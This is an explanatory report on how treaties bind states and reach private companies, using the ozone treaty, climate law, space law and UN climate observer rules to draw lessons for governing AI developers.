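# Companies and researchers in international AI governance: what ozone, climate, internet and cyber agreements show

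## How a treaty reaches companies and individuals

Treaties bind the states that join them, which creates a difficulty for artificial intelligence because states build very little of it. Companies now account for over 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The makers of the most capable systems also disclose the least about them, and increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the datasets and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

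Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a report by the news site Axios that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the ones people can use. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders cannot easily check the comparison. By the same account, an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Some employees at both companies think their company should stop training new models, so a company and its own researchers can evidently want different things from a treaty.

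International lawyers call these people and firms non-state actors. The term covers any participant in international affairs, such as a research body or campaign group, that is not a government or an organisation of governments.

### Who can join a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law (Article 2). Every state has the capacity to conclude treaties (Article 6), but the convention gives companies no such capacity.

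Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. First, a minister or another authorised person signs the text, which for most large treaties does not yet bind the state. The state binds itself later by ratifying, or formally accepting, the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Between the two steps, Article 18 requires the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state becomes a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. Some states never take the second step. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 and never ratified it.

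A party must perform the treaty in good faith, and under Article 27 it cannot use its own national law as an excuse for failing to. If a government ratifies a treaty that limits some kind of AI training and its parliament never passes a law to enforce the limit, the government is in breach. But in most countries, a company that continues the training has broken no rule, because its duties come from national law.

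Implementing law is the national law through which a state makes a treaty's rules apply to companies and people under its authority. Countries differ in how much of it they need. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes nobody's legal duties until Parliament legislates, while in the Netherlands, some treaty provisions bind people directly once the government has published them.

A company ordinarily cannot become a party to a treaty because of the rules on international legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, make treaties and bring international claims. States have it because they are states, and organisations such as the UN get it from the treaties that set them up. On the traditional view, everyone else has only as much of it as states choose to grant. Some scholars think globalisation is loosening this dependence on states, but treaty-making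 still follows the traditional view. States do sometimes give companies a formal role. When governments founded the satellite organisation Intelsat by treaty in 1971, telecommunications operators they had designated, including the private American firm Comsat, signed an operating agreement alongside the treaty.

Companies can also hold rights under treaties they never joined. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, by the climate lawyer van Asselt, notes that firms use investment treaties to challenge public policies that hurt their investments, including fossil fuel phase-outs. An AI developer with foreign subsidiaries could presumably use them to challenge a strict AI law. So international law already lets some companies sue governments, but it places few duties on the companies themselves.

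### Four routes

States that want a treaty to change private conduct have four ways of going about it, and many agreements mix them.

Usually a treaty puts duties on states, and each state carries them out through its own laws. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, each party must pursue domestic measures to meet its emission target, and national law then limits what a power company may emit. This approach uses courts, inspectors and fines that already exist, but a company's duties are weak wherever national law is weak. The Council of Europe's AI convention works this way too, though it lets each party choose how to deal with private developers.

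Negotiators can instead write a direct obligation, a duty that the treaty itself places on a company or person. Under the international conventions on oil pollution, the owner of a tanker that spills its cargo is liable for the damage. National courts usually still hear the claims, but the state loses most of its freedom to decide who owes what. Individuals can have direct obligations too. The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide and war crimes under its founding treaty, but it has no power to try companies.

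A third way for a treaty to reach companies is through a contract or licence from an international body. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters, signs exploration contracts with companies that a state has agreed to sponsor. The companies themselves agree to the terms because the Authority controls something they want. No international body has similar control over anything AI developers need. The closest equivalent is a single chip foundry in Taiwan, which Stanford HAI reports makes the chips that supply almost all of the computing power behind notable models, but a company runs that foundry under the laws of one government.

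Finally, non-state actors can take part without any legal duty, by observing, advising or signing voluntary pledges. Observers may sit in treaty meetings and sometimes speak, but they have no vote. Voluntary pledges are public commitments that no court can enforce as a treaty. At the Seoul AI summit of 2024, a group of Korean and global technology companies adopted a business pledge, while government leaders and ministers issued two declarations (Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

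### What a state owes for its companies

When a treaty works through implementing law, its effect on companies and individuals depends heavily on how much a state must regulate. Part of that duty predates any climate or AI treaty and comes from customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. In 1941 an arbitration panel ruled that Canada was responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had drifted over the border and damaged land in the United States. The panel held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

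On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, applied this line of cases to climate change in an advisory opinion. The opinion does not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges adopted it.

The judges held that states have a duty of due diligence, meaning they must make reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm to the environment, including harm by private actors under their authority. They described this as a duty of conduct, which a state breaches if it does not try but meets if it does everything reasonably available to it, even if harm follows.

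According to the judges, reasonable efforts require a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them, covering private operators as well as public ones. The state must also monitor how the system works. It should assess risks beforehand and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state's means, so a rich country with a capable civil service has to do more than a poor one. Unlike a treaty obligation, the customary duty also applies to states that have not joined the climate treaties.

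Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions that private companies produced. The judges answered that the question does not arise, because the companies' acts are not attributed to the state. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, for example where it has not taken the legal measures needed to limit its companies' emissions.

Suppose firms in two countries cause identical damage abroad. The first country had a licensing law, inspectors and a record of prosecutions, but its firm deceived the inspectors. The second country had none of these. Only the second country has committed an internationally wrongful act, and neither firm has breached international law.

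Van Asselt finds the opinion restrained about companies. The judges did not suggest that firms have climate obligations of their own, gave little detail on what national rules should contain, and did not address what states must do about their companies' conduct abroad. They also did not take up a point the seabed tribunal had raised in 2011, that a company's conduct can count as the state's own if the state has empowered the company to act as its organ or has adopted the conduct. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further three weeks earlier. Its judges found that companies have their own responsibilities on climate, listed laws that states should pass, and asked for closer supervision of the companies whose activities create the most risk. That last idea would apply easily to AI, where a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time)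 account for most of the concern.

The 2025 opinion concerns the environment, but the judges relied on a 1949 case about mines in the Corfu Channel, where the Court had stated the much broader principle that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. A rogue AI system or a large AI-run cyberattack could fall under that principle, though a government could fairly object that the 2025 opinion has no bearing on software.

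Evidence is the harder problem. The judges set a stringent standard for climate because they regarded the risk as "indisputably established", which nobody can say of most catastrophic AI risks. They added that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off preventive action, and that a state which disregards plausible signs of risk fails to exercise due diligence. An AI case would probably depend on that passage.

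### The stricter rule for space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 handles private companies differently. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the state concerned. This was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted companies to be allowed too. The negotiators allowed companies on condition that their governments took responsibility for them.

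Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty goes, but on the usual reading a private operator's act counts as the state's own. A government that licensed an operator carefully and was deceived would therefore still be responsible, though it would escape blame under a due diligence standard. In December 2021, China complained to the UN Secretary-General that satellites of the American company SpaceX had twice come close to its space station, and reminded the treaty's parties, not the company, of their responsibility.

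An AI treaty could copy the clause in one sentence, which would give governments a strong motive to supervise their developers. But governments would find the clause much harder to accept for AI than for space, because rocket launches are few and visible from far away, whereas a training run takes place inside a data centre and the finished model is a file. They would be especially wary of answering for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a stranger on another continent might commit the harmful act. The states with the largest AI industries would have the most to lose by agreeing, and a treaty without them would achieve little.

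### Who gets into the room

Companies and campaigners have far more access to international organisations than they used to. *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito, 2016) cites an estimate that 56 percent of these organisations offered outsiders some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 percent in 2010. These outsiders include campaign groups, foundations and scientific communities as well as companies, and their access can be very limited.

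The best predictor of openness in that research is how democratic an organisation's members are. Democracies tend to extend their habits of consultation abroad, while autocracies see openness as a way for domestic opponents to find allies. *Explaining the transnational design of international organizations* (2014) adds two factors: whether the organisation needs what outsiders can offer, and how much its members worry about sovereignty. For AI these two factors work against each other, because governments badly need the companies' technical knowledge but also regard AI as a matter of national power. On this evidence, a UN body that includes every autocracy should be less open than a club of democracies.

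Private actors can also lose access. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, argues that states decide whether to admit private actors and can reverse that decision. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), and nearly all of its money went to projects it had chosen. Developing countries then led a push for rules on how the WHO deals with private funders. In financial reporting, accountants' associations from ten countries set up a private board to write standards. After more than a hundred countries had adopted the standards, the board came under a monitoring body that states control.

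Natorski finds the same hierarchy in AI diplomacy up to mid-2025. Non-state actors mostly take part in early consultations, while governments set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide who else may attend. More than 2,000 delegates took part in the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had begun negotiating the joint statement before the summit opened. For UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, an expert group wrote the preliminary draft, and governments then negotiated among themselves.

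This evidence is good on formal decisions and weaker on influence, as Natorski acknowledges. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) separates four questions about non-state actors: what they want, whether they have access, whether they use it, and whether they change the rules. The access figures cover only the second. Participation depends heavily on money, which favours large technology companies over campaign groups. A company can also shape its government's position at home long before any summit.

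Daugirdas nevertheless thinks that governments are still in charge, and cites a case from March 2026. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the limits the company had placed on the use of its AI. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules". The case shows what a government can do to a developer in its own territory, but most of the states that would vote on an AI treaty have no frontier developer in theirs and no comparable threat to use against one.

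## The ozone treaty: producers regulated through states

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is the 1987 treaty that ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up into the stratosphere and break down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest was the American firm DuPont. These companies are not parties to the treaty, so its limits apply to states, which impose them on their own companies through licences and quotas.

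Only 24 governments and the European Community signed the treaty on its first day in 1987. It now has 198 parties, and *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention that offers ozone as a lesson for AI, mistakenly describes all 198 UN members meeting in Montreal that year. The early members agreed that the treaty would take effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

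Those first commitments were also modest. Developed countries agreed to freeze their CFC production and then halve it by about the end of the century, while developing countries got a grace period. Governments then tightened the limits at their regular meetings. IISD, a research institute whose reporters follow UN environmental talks, explains in its *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) that adding a new gas takes an amendment that states must ratify, but a stricter deadline for a gas already on the list is an "adjustment", which enters into force automatically. By 1992 the parties had brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996. Companies that had planned around the 1987 schedule lost years of sales, even though no parliament had ratified the new deadline.

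### Counting at the factory gate

A ban on using CFCs would have needed inspectors in every workshop that filled a refrigerator. The negotiators chose to measure what each country made and traded, which officials could do with records from a few factories and ports. The current method is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* (the secretariat is the treaty's permanent staff). Each party multiplies the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, a weight that compares the damage done by a tonne of that gas with the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11. It then adds up the weighted figures for a group of gases:

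Consumption = production + imports − exports

In the treaty, "consumption" means the new supply that stays in the country, whoever uses it. Gas that a company destroys or turns entirely into another chemical does not count as production.

Suppose a country handles two gases in the base year, 1986. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8. The tonnages are invented.

| | CFC-11 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Weighted total |
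|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 10,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Imports | 1,000 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Exports | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| Consumption | | | 11,200 |

Halving both figures gives a production limit of 7,000 weighted tonnes and a consumption limit of 5,600. If the country's factories make the full 7,000 and it imports nothing, it must export at least 1,400.

The national regulator then divides the production limit among companies. If it does so in proportion to their 1986 output, a firm that made 60 percent of the total gets a quota of 4,200 weighted tonnes. The firm can use this to make 4,200 tonnes of CFC-11, 5,250 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mixture of the two. If it exceeds its quota, it breaks national law and the regulator can fine it. If the country as a whole exceeds 7,000 weighted tonnes, the state has breached the treaty.

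The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a system much like this in 1988, giving companies free allowances in proportion to their 1986 business. The system favoured the companies it restricted, because prices would rise as supply shrank while customers still needed CFCs, and no newcomer could enter the market. Congress took back some of the expected windfall with a tax on CFCs from 1990.

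### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon. By the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). In 1974 University of California chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont called for more research and promised Congress it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It also warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

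Shoppers turned away from aerosols before regulators acted. The household products company Johnson Wax dropped CFCs in 1975, and the EPA banned them in non-essential aerosols in 1978. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of the company's strategy. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments had rejected the American approach. From then on, DuPont argued that any further controls should be international. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users that opposed new American rules.

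By 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. This seemed to favour DuPont, and the company stopped paying for research on substitutes. Two years later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began analyzing the effects of growing CFC production and found that almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their advice that output should stop growing. That September DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit, and a year later it backed the treaty, though it had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years where the EPA wanted ten.

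DuPont still resisted deeper cuts after the signing. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Steed, by then the environmental manager, said it would take years to test the alternatives for toxicity and build new plants.

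DuPont said it had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think its commercial interests mattered at least as much. CFCs had become a poor business, with too much capacity, flat prices and large discounts for big customers. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals that few firms could make, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments ending the sale of CFCs. Buyers were unlikely to resist this strongly, because the gas was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

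Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, so it does not explain why the company abandoned CFCs, as is often claimed. In 1986 DuPont had some promising compounds and a justified confidence in its chemists, but not yet ready substitutes. Jehn (2026), in a review of the treaty's history, writes that producers accepted regulation only after they had found substitutes, and European rivals suspected in 1986 that DuPont had made a breakthrough. But DuPont had cut its research years earlier, and Smith finds that its spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average until the treaty was signed. It made a concerted effort only in 1988. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, says that there could be no substitutes without regulation, while many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

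The two explanations fit different decisions. The commercial one fits DuPont's decision of September 1986, when the company expected American regulation whatever it did and stood to gain if its foreign rivals faced the same limits. It fits the March 1988 decision less well, because the chairman had defended the old position three weeks before the announcement and the main change in between was in the evidence. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, seven years after the announcement, and told its shareholders that governments and customers had asked it to continue.

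Smith notes that CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so the company could have absorbed the loss if it was wrong. She describes DuPont and other multinationals as "parties to the treaty-making process", which is true only in a loose sense, because states made the final decisions and bore the legal duties. The companies attended the negotiations and lobbied their governments at home, and their assurance that substitutes were possible may have made states willing to sign.

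### Engineers who judge exemptions

Some users could not give up the chemicals on schedule, and governments lacked the expertise to judge which difficulties were real. In 1990 the parties set up the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to advise them. Its five technical committees cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees. Many are engineers who work or consult for companies that make or use the chemicals, and others come from universities and government laboratories.

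A company that wants an exemption must persuade its government to nominate the use. The relevant committee then examines the case, the panel makes a recommendation, and the parties decide. Under rules from 1992, a use is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative is acceptable. The user must also have tried to reduce its emissions, and stocks of old or recycled gas must be too small to meet the need. Asthma inhalers containing CFCs qualified for years. Exemptions expire and are reviewed, which the essay *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* credits with keeping up the pressure for further cuts.

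The panel's terms of reference require members to serve as individuals, without instructions from governments or employers. Members declare their financial and business interests each year, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. A member with a conflict of interest takes no part in the work it affects. Governments nominate the panel's members and endorse their appointment by consensus at the annual meeting of the parties. Committee co-chairs choose most of the other experts, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

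These rules cannot remove a bias that comes from who can afford to serve. The secretariat pays for the travel of experts from developing countries, but those from rich countries generally have to find their own money, and employers with a stake in the outcome have the most reason to provide it.

The most criticised exemptions concern methyl bromide, a fumigant that kills pests in soil and stored goods. Developed countries agreed to stop using it by 2005 except where a use was "critical". That test was looser than the one for CFCs, because a government could cite the "significant market disruption" its farmers would suffer. The United States, with California's strawberry growers in mind, asked for so much that the parties held a special meeting in 2004. They allowed it about 8,900 tonnes for 2005, or 35 percent of what it had used in 1991. Ten other countries shared roughly half that amount.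 The sociologist Brian Gareau has argued that the process protected the growers' competitive position under the cover of technical assessment. The exemptions shrank every year or so after that, and the one for American strawberries ended after 2016.

A larger gap in the methyl bromide rules has no end date. The limits exclude fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows in its text for developing countries. The methyl bromide committee told governments in July 2026 that the treaty had phased out 62,000 tonnes, but that the amount in the air had stopped falling because quarantine and pre-shipment uses continued. The committee added that effective and safer alternatives existed, but governments, which would have to close the gap, have not done so. New Zealand and China have sharply reduced their consumption over the past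 decade, while India and Pakistan have considerably increased theirs.

The value of expert advice also depends on industry's willingness to act on it. Aircraft still rely on halon 1301, an ozone-destroying gas, to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The fire committee expects supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years, and says that aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least another 50 years. A partial replacement exists, but airlines and manufacturers will not commit to it while regulators consider restricting the wider family of fluorinated chemicals it belongs to. In the same session in July 2026, the panel described itself as policy neutral but called the popular label "forever chemicals" misleading for many members of that family, an argument that chemical makers also use. The panel may well be right on the chemistry, but readers without the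 expertise to check have to trust that the disclosure rules are working.

### The trade ban and the fund

A treaty among a few producing countries could have driven the industry abroad, which Article 4 was meant to prevent. From 1990 parties had to ban imports of the controlled gases from any state outside the treaty, and from 1993 they also faced limits on exporting to such states. Under the original wording of the consumption formula, which the Ozone Secretariat still publishes, parties could also no longer subtract exports to non-parties from 1993. If 1,000 tonnes of the CFC-11 exports in the example above had gone to a non-party, the exporting country's consumption would have risen from 11,200 to 12,200 weighted tonnes, and its own users would have had to use less.

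A company in a non-party state thus lost its customers in every member state and, soon, its foreign suppliers too. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this reversed the usual incentive in environmental treaties, which is for a country to let others pay for the cleanup.

The ban was not the only reason countries joined the treaty. China and India stayed out at first, then joined in 1991 and 1992, after governments agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays the "incremental costs" of meeting the limits in developing countries, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new gas. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee. Much of the money goes to private manufacturers, and the panel's cost estimates for manufacturing deduct 15 percent for foreign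 ownership so that the fund does not pay for multinationals' share. The fund still brought new customers to Western companies selling the new chemicals.

The main dispute is still over how much money donors should give. The panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year round was a record $965 million. Donors such as the United States and New Zealand had complained that earlier rounds were too generous and left large sums unspent. The size of the carry-over supports that complaint. Small countries answered that they face high fixed costs for training and licensing however little gas they use.

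### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, and reported production was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012, based on measurements from remote stations around the world. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not explain the change. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases. The scientists estimated that emissions had gone up by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

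Two groups then traced CFC-11 emissions to China. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) talked to foam makers there, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined readings from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. This increase made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Few other regions had stations close enough to detect a source, so the rest of the global rise may have come from places that nobody was measuring.

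Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, shut down illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions had fallen sharply. The parties adopted decisions on the episode in 2018 and 2019 but did not find China in breach. China's official reports had shown no illegal production, and the treaty's compliance committee works mainly from what governments report.

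The episode is the best test of a treaty that works through states, and it supports both optimists and sceptics about such treaties. Small, obscure firms broke the rules for about six years, and the official reporting system missed them. But scientists could still detect the gas, and after they published their findings, the government used its power to close factories. EIA says the case exposed major gaps in the treaty's monitoring, reporting, verification and compliance.

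### Compliance in 2026

Governments have been slow to close those gaps. A similar discrepancy now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Companies are supposed to capture and destroy it, but the air contains far more of it than governments' reports imply. NRDC, an American environmental group, compares this discrepancy with the one for CFC-11 and points out that several regions have no monitoring stations.

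HFCs, which chemical companies sold as replacements for the older gases, do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. Governments therefore brought them under the treaty in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment. The amendment will cut HFC use by about 80 percent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By August 2026, 174 of the treaty's 198 parties had accepted the amendment. Its own ban on trade with countries that have not accepted it begins in 2033.

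At the November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged one another to share data on HFC-23 voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or on stricter licensing to stop illegal trade. In July, Saudi Arabia and India had insisted that any stations be voluntary and not be used for policing. India also objected to publishing the names of countries that fail to report, saying this could seem punitive.

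The reporting system works as designed. IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that 194 of the 198 parties submitted their 2024 figures on time. Iceland was one of the four that were late. A committee of ten states, elected for two-year terms, handles breaches. It usually asks the state in breach for a plan with dates and gives it time to catch up, often with money from the fund. Libya returned to compliance in this way.

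North Korea repeatedly exceeded its limits on making and using HCFCs, the gases that first replaced CFCs. In November 2025 the parties suspended its right to trade in HCFCs with any other party until it complies, the first time they had done this to a member. North Korea is now in much the same position as a non-party, but only for these chemicals. The suspension will hurt it less than it would most countries, since it already trades little.

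### How well the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI disagree about whether the ozone treaty is a useful precedent. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to concentrate the most advanced AI research in one international body, cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. Under a post by Tom Dlal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called ozone a poor guide to AI because it was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few plants and simple substitutes. A reply argued that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of leading laboratories in one country.

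The optimists have a reasonable case on the number of producers. The main CFC makers would have fit on a one-page list, and so would today's frontier developers, although some of those are Chinese and the reply above leaves them out. A quota system needs little more than a short list of firms and a government with authority over each of them.

The *How to Flip the Script* essay also denies that ozone was easy. DuPont, for example, had stopped working on substitutes and invested seriously in them only after governments acted. On this view, nobody should expect a safe alternative to dangerous AI systems before there are rules that create demand for it. The International Science Council, reporting the work of Charles Sabel and David Victor, adds that negotiators began with little agreement about the risks and left companies and local regulators to work out solutions together. Governments that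 disagree about AI risk could presumably begin the same way.

But a CFC substitute had to do one job, such as keeping food cold, and chemists could test whether it did. A replacement for a frontier model is much less clear, because the model's ability to do many things well makes it useful and is also much of what makes it dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, attributes the success of ozone cooperation to clear scientific agreement, available alternatives and help for those who lose out. It considers cooperation on AI harder because development is faster, the actors are more varied and the competitive stakes are more immediate.

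AI companies' incentives also differ from DuPont's. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a fiftieth of its sales and it expected to earn more from their substitutes. Companies whose main business is advanced AI have no comparable alternative. Maxwell and Briscoe suggest finding firms within an industry that would gain from a rule and allying them with campaigners in coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Some AI developers might well gain from strict safety requirements that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Their support would help a treaty pass, but it would also be a reason to examine the requirements closely for regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to favour the companies they are meant to restrain.

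The largest difference between regulating CFCs and regulating AI models is that officials can count CFCs more easily. A tonne of CFC-11 comes out of a factory, crosses borders in a container and needs replacing once it leaks away, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another at almost no cost. Production quotas and import bans do little about copies already in circulation. This is one reason AI proposals tend to focus on chips, which are physical. The ozone formula also depends on an agreed weight for each gas. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the danger of a model, and adding up the risks of several models might not mean anything.

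Finally, scientists could check compliance with the ozone treaty without relying on anyone's honesty. Illegally produced CFC-11 ended up in the shared atmosphere, where they could measure it from another country without permission. Intelligence agencies might notice the electricity and chips used in a secret AI training run, but a stolen or copied model running on rented computers gives off nothing that a neighbouring state could sample. An AI treaty that relied on governments' own reports would be like the ozone treaty without its monitoring stations. In the CFC-11 case, governments reported production close to zero despite the illegal production.

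## The UN climate regime: observers, carbon-credit auditors and corporate pledges

The ozone negotiators dealt with a handful of chemical companies that had other products to sell. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, steelworks and car, and oil and coal companies have no comparable substitute to sell. Governments have tried to limit these emissions through three treaties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 set up a yearly conference of the parties, or COP. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding limits, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 has every country choose its own target. All three place their duties on states, but companies take part as observers at the conferences, sellers of carbon credits that private auditors check, and signatories of voluntary pledges.

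### Admission to the talks

Article 7(6) of the convention lets any organisation "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" attend as an observer unless at least a third of the parties present object. The secretariat applies stricter conditions (UNFCCC, 2025). An organisation must be a non-profit and a legal entity in its own right, have at least one full year of accounts, and confidentially name its funders for the past two years. Companies and individuals cannot apply. According to UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status*, some applicants wait six or seven years for an answer.

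Companies can easily get round the ban through trade associations, which are usually non-profits even if every member is an oil company. Individual researchers find it harder to attend, because universities can apply only as a whole and a scientist needs a badge from a university, a campaign group or a government. Climate science reaches governments mainly through a separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If AI talks copied this rule, an industry association could attend, but a laboratory employee who disagreed with it would have to find another organisation willing to give them a badge.

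Most admitted organisations belong to one of nine groups, which the secretariat calls constituencies. UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022) explains that the business and environmental constituencies date from before the first COP. The secretariat later recognised groups for local governments (1995), indigenous peoples (2001), researchers (2003), trade unions (2008), and women and young people (both 2011). The ninth, for farmers, was still provisional in 2022. A constituency can speak in the main hall, meet officials and send people to small workshops.

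Observer places at the climate talks are scarce. The convention took 14 years to admit its first 1,000 organisations but only four to go from 2,000 to 3,000, according to a UNFCCC background note. Observers nominated about 30,000 people for COP26 in Glasgow in 2021 and received about 10,000 places. Nearly three-quarters of the observers who got in came from the UN's "Western Europe and others" group, which includes Canada and Australia, so the open rule has favoured organisations that can afford to send people.

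### Counting the lobbyists

The best-known figures on industry attendance come from a coalition of more than 450 campaign groups that wants fossil fuel companies out of the talks. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) reports 1,602 lobbyists at the 2025 conference in Belém, or about one in every 25 participants. Only Brazil, the host, sent more people. The coalition's earlier totals were 1,773 for Baku in 2024 and 2,456 for Dubai in 2023, according to The New Indian Express' *Big Oil lobbyists outnumber climate vulnerable nations at Brazil summit*. The number has fallen for two years, but lobbyists' share of participants rose by 12 percent between Baku and Belém because the conference shrank.

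Researchers produce these totals by going through the UN's provisional list of participants line by line. They look at the delegation that gave each person a badge and at the employer or affiliation the person declared. If either one can "reasonably be assumed" to aim to influence policy in the interests of the fossil fuel industry, they count the person as a lobbyist.

This method misses anyone who hides a connection to the fossil-fuel industry, but it counts everyone on a listed delegation, whatever they came to do. For example, the ten largest trade associations on the 2025 list include Abeeólica, which represents Brazil's wind-power industry. It is fair to conclude that well over a thousand people with ties to the fossil-fuel industry attend each year, and that a smaller, unknown number go to defend oil and gas.

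The Kick Big Polluters Out coalition used a different method for COP31, which Türkiye hosted in Antalya in November 2026, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for earlier COPs. Its *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covers 103 companies and associations with poor scores from InfluenceMap, a research group that rates how companies lobby on climate. They had roughly 500 delegates. About 200 came on the badges of non-governmental organisations and about 300 came through governments: 222 on overflow badges (which a state gives to people outside its negotiating team), 45 as guests of Türkiye and 31 on official negotiating delegations.

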